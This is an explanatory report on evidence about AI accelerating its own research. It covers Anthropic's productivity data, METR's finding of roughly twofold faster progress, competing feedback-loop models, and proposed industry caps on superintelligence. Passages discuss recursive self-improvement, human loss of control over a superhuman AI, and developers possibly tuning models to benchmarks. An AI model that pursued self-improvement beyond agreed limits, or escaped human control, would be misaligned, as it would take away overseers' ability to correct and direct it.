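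Reed answers that researchers can't tell which learning method is best without a varied set of real problems to try it on. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he extends the argument to AI research, which includes running huge computer clusters and making chips. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, the first months of recordings wouldn't be enough, and learning to use them would take longer still. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI companies, says in the same article that a shortage of human experts holds this work back and that rushing it produces "slop".

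Reed makes a good case that a system couldn't master most jobs before starting them. People can't either, and they learn on the job, so the more important question is how long an AI system would need to do the same. Both sides answer it using cases very different from the one in dispute. Chess and Go have exact rules and give a clear result within hours, which makes AlphaZero a poor guide to learning how to run a company. Self-driving cars, which sceptics cite, took decades partly because mistakes on the road can kill people, and they used much less efficient learning methods than the one Forethought expects. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, so fast learning is possible, but AI researchers may not soon find out how to achieve it.

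A lack of real-world feedback would limit how far an AI system could improve at many skills if it were never used outside the data centre. Once companies deployed it, the system could keep improving at those skills, but only as fast as customers, courts and hospitals produced results to learn from. Transformer reports that the two sides disagree mainly about timing. Those who expect little delay think AI could begin to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while the sceptics expect it to take perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or more.

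## What has been observed inside AI companies

Historical estimates mostly cover years when people did nearly all AI research. By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work at the leading companies, so people could begin to observe the feedback loop directly. The fullest public evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It comes partly from Anthropic and partly from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside the company.

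### Anthropic's figures and scenarios

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote the essay *When AI builds itself* for the Anthropic Institute, using Anthropic data up to May 2026. The table gives some of their figures.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new company code written by Claude | Under 10%, early 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
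| Speed-up that Claude achieves on a small AI training program | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, November 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Cases where Claude's next research step beat a researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

Favaro and Clark warn that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that under standard economic models the increase still implies that each researcher's output has more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

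In March 2026, 130 research staff estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was four times as much. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure to be somewhat lower, and people are poor judges of such things. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as letting every employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast.

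The speed-up test is more objective because a clock measures the result. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast. But the goal is fixed in advance, and the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was.

The last row of the table concerns judgement, which Favaro and Clark consider the main advantage people still have. They found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, then chose between Claude's suggestion and the researcher's actual step. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it chose Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement is improving, but the test doesn't show that it is better than a researcher's.

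Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures:

1. *The trend stalls.* The rising curves turn out to be S-curves. Good research judgement might not come from more computing power and data, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea. Chips, electricity or connections between machines could also run short.
2. *Efficiency gains compound.* AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people choose the direction and judge the results.
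3. *AI builds its own successors.* The supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods then set the pace.

They think the evidence points to the second. They include the first, a stall, "for completeness" and consider it unlikely because no ability they can measure has stopped following its curve. That is weak evidence against a stall, since an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential until it nears the bend.

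In the second future, the work that AI cannot speed up limits the overall pace of progress, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review has already become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. Staff also have more new ideas than they can pursue. The company now has Claude review code too, which should ease the delay.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

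For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment's methods and results in detail.

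METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Most of the published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
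| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do.

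METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI would be adding about 0.8 times the old rate and other causes about 0.2 times. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

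*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the published data and found that the scores also fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that such a jump might come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or from one unusually large training run. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, adds that a jump caused by a large training run could be temporary. METR's finding about training compute counts against the large-run explanation for the year as a whole. Even on dprkay's reading, progress is clearly faster after the jump than before it.

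Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Both estimates used Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

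#### Bottlenecks and withheld evidence

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also observed no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up. Bottlenecks such as slow code review can still hold back part of the work while AI research as a whole accelerates. The finding covers only about one year, so it doesn't show how far AI could eventually improve.

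Outsiders cannot check METR's assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company gives evaluators access to such information because it cannot safely publish all of it.

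METR's staff saw the unpublished evidence, so their judgement deserves more weight than a guess from public data. But METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

#### Counting discoveries

Another weakness of test scores is that models are reaching the top of many tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

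People can instead count the discoveries that AI helps to make. In an August 2026 METR note, "Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?", Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery.

Such counts require no access to a company and have no maximum score, but they reflect effort as well as ability. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. A rise in such finds could come from cheaper searching as well as from a more capable model. Of the three fields, algorithms matter most for self-improvement, because a better algorithm can be used directly to build the next AI system.

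### Cotra's extrapolation

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the missing evidence. The estimate has three steps:

1. Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to speed up by more than the total does. For example, if each source normally contributes one unit of growth a year, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms. Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's result.
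2. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, research output grows with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary increase might be about 10 times.

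Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12 times. Cotra compares the effect to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is a much stronger claim than the fourfold gain that Redwood Research thought very unlikely only months earlier, so either AI improved very quickly or the calculation overstates its effect. The answer depends heavily on the second step. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, labour would have to rise only about 3 to 5 times.

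Cotra then suggests that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, each improvement in AI has to speed up researchers enough to bring the next one sooner, even though the remaining improvements are harder to find. METR's data show that progress got faster, but not that it will keep getting faster. If a new leading model takes about three months to train, as Forethought estimates, a company can train only about four in a year, one after another. Most of the progress would then have to come from very large gains in each model, or from quicker changes made between models.

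### Naam's weak feedback loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, expects very rapid progress but no sudden explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued from trends in published data that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He saw no sign of acceleration, and thought companies needed exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI too, just to keep up the existing pace.

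Suppose that, in a loop of that strength, every 1% improvement in AI leads, through better AI researchers, to a further 0.2%. That leads to another 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. Progress is a quarter faster than it would be without the loop, but it doesn't keep accelerating. At half that strength, the loop adds only 11%. The loop becomes self-sustaining when every 1% improvement leads to at least another 1%.

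METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is hard to reconcile with such a weak loop. If AI raises progress to 1.8 times its old rate, then by the same calculation each 1% must lead to a further 0.44%. This is more than twice Naam's upper figure, but less than half the level at which the loop would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues get a similar result, estimating the average gain in research productivity at about three-fifths of their threshold. Both calculations rely on uncertain estimates of how much AI helps, and both describe an average, so the loop may be stronger now.

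Mowshowitz also argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who saw only the public models could still hold that view, and Naam could not have seen the unreleased models' scores. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, had already pointed out that it rests on many assumptions. Smith also doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to seem godlike with or without an intelligence explosion. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be the next to do so.

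### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks AI self-improvement is real but loses some of its gains. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that an intelligence explosion requires AI to keep improving AI, each improvement to bring a bigger one, and nothing to be lost along the way. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

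Lambert's first reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An AI agent can do very well at reducing one number, such as a model's error on a test, but a model with fewer errors isn't always more useful. The best human researchers make many ideas work together. He says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more.

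One of Anthropic's experiments supports Lambert. The company gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

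Favaro and Clark would reply that most progress in AI comes from narrow work. Great ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers make systems larger, see what breaks and fix it. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, people who spend all their time choosing them can direct far more work than before.

METR's result is evidence against only part of Lambert's case. AECI scores had been rising in a roughly straight line and then began rising faster, contrary to his expectation of steady progress. But the scores measure well-specified tasks, the kind on which he expects AI to do well, and METR is uncertain how they relate to broader ability. If AI improves more slowly at harder research tasks, those tasks will eventually limit the overall rate of progress.

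### Why a doubling in speed cannot locate a ceiling

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop in AI self-improvement into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, but he has changed his mind less about the second. Progress has doubled, and a year of faster progress has not caused a shortage of computing power for experiments. This refutes some economists' prediction that a shortage would come almost at once, but it could still come later.

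Such a limit could stay hidden. If research labour has risen tenfold, research output rises 3.2-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and 2.5-fold with an elasticity of 0.75. METR's estimate is far too imprecise to distinguish the two. If labour rises a thousandfold, output rises 32-fold with an elasticity of 1 but only 6-fold with 0.75. At 0.75, output can never rise more than eightfold, however much labour AI provides.

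A ceiling on capability is even easier to miss than a limit on speed, because more research can make up for the shrinking room to improve. On the logistic curve, growth at half the ceiling is half as fast as it would be with no ceiling. If AI has meanwhile made research four times as effective, progress will be twice as fast as before. An observer would see progress double in speed and no bottleneck, even though capability could double only once more.

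The same doubling could also be permanent but go no further. If every 1% improvement leads to another 0.5%, progress settles at twice its old speed. A self-sustaining loop would also pass through that speed before reaching much higher ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare growth in research effort with growth in capability over several generations of models. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress would help, but they are among the evidence it withheld.

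A later slowdown would also be hard to interpret, because the tests may have no hard questions left or developers may have decided to stop.

### Limits set by choice

Chalmers thought that if an intelligence explosion did not happen, the most likely reason would be unwillingness to build better machines. By late 2026, leaders of AI companies were proposing limits. In October, Newton reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026) that several speakers at a conference of AI executives, officials and researchers had suggested limiting how intelligent a system may become. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would limit how fast systems improve but not how intelligent they become.

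On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote that AI developers should agree on how far their systems may surpass people. Under the plan, described in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding.

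People could raise this ceiling, and it would hold only as long as the agreement behind it did. Newton points out that nobody yet has the means to enforce such limits, and that no single company or country could impose them on the rest. Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but they note that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

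Developers would also need a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a model's *perplexity* after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The *loss* is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

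The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's results from tests on company code that the models had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between those points. A large change in ability can therefore correspond to a small change in loss, so developers would have to set any limit based on loss very precisely.

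Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's losses but noted that each company tests its models on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable. He also argued that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well, and that this shift might be more dangerous.

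OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The 15.5-point difference arose after pretraining and is about as much as Anthropic's models gained in a year before October 2025. Under a limit based on perplexity, the two models would have counted as equally capable.
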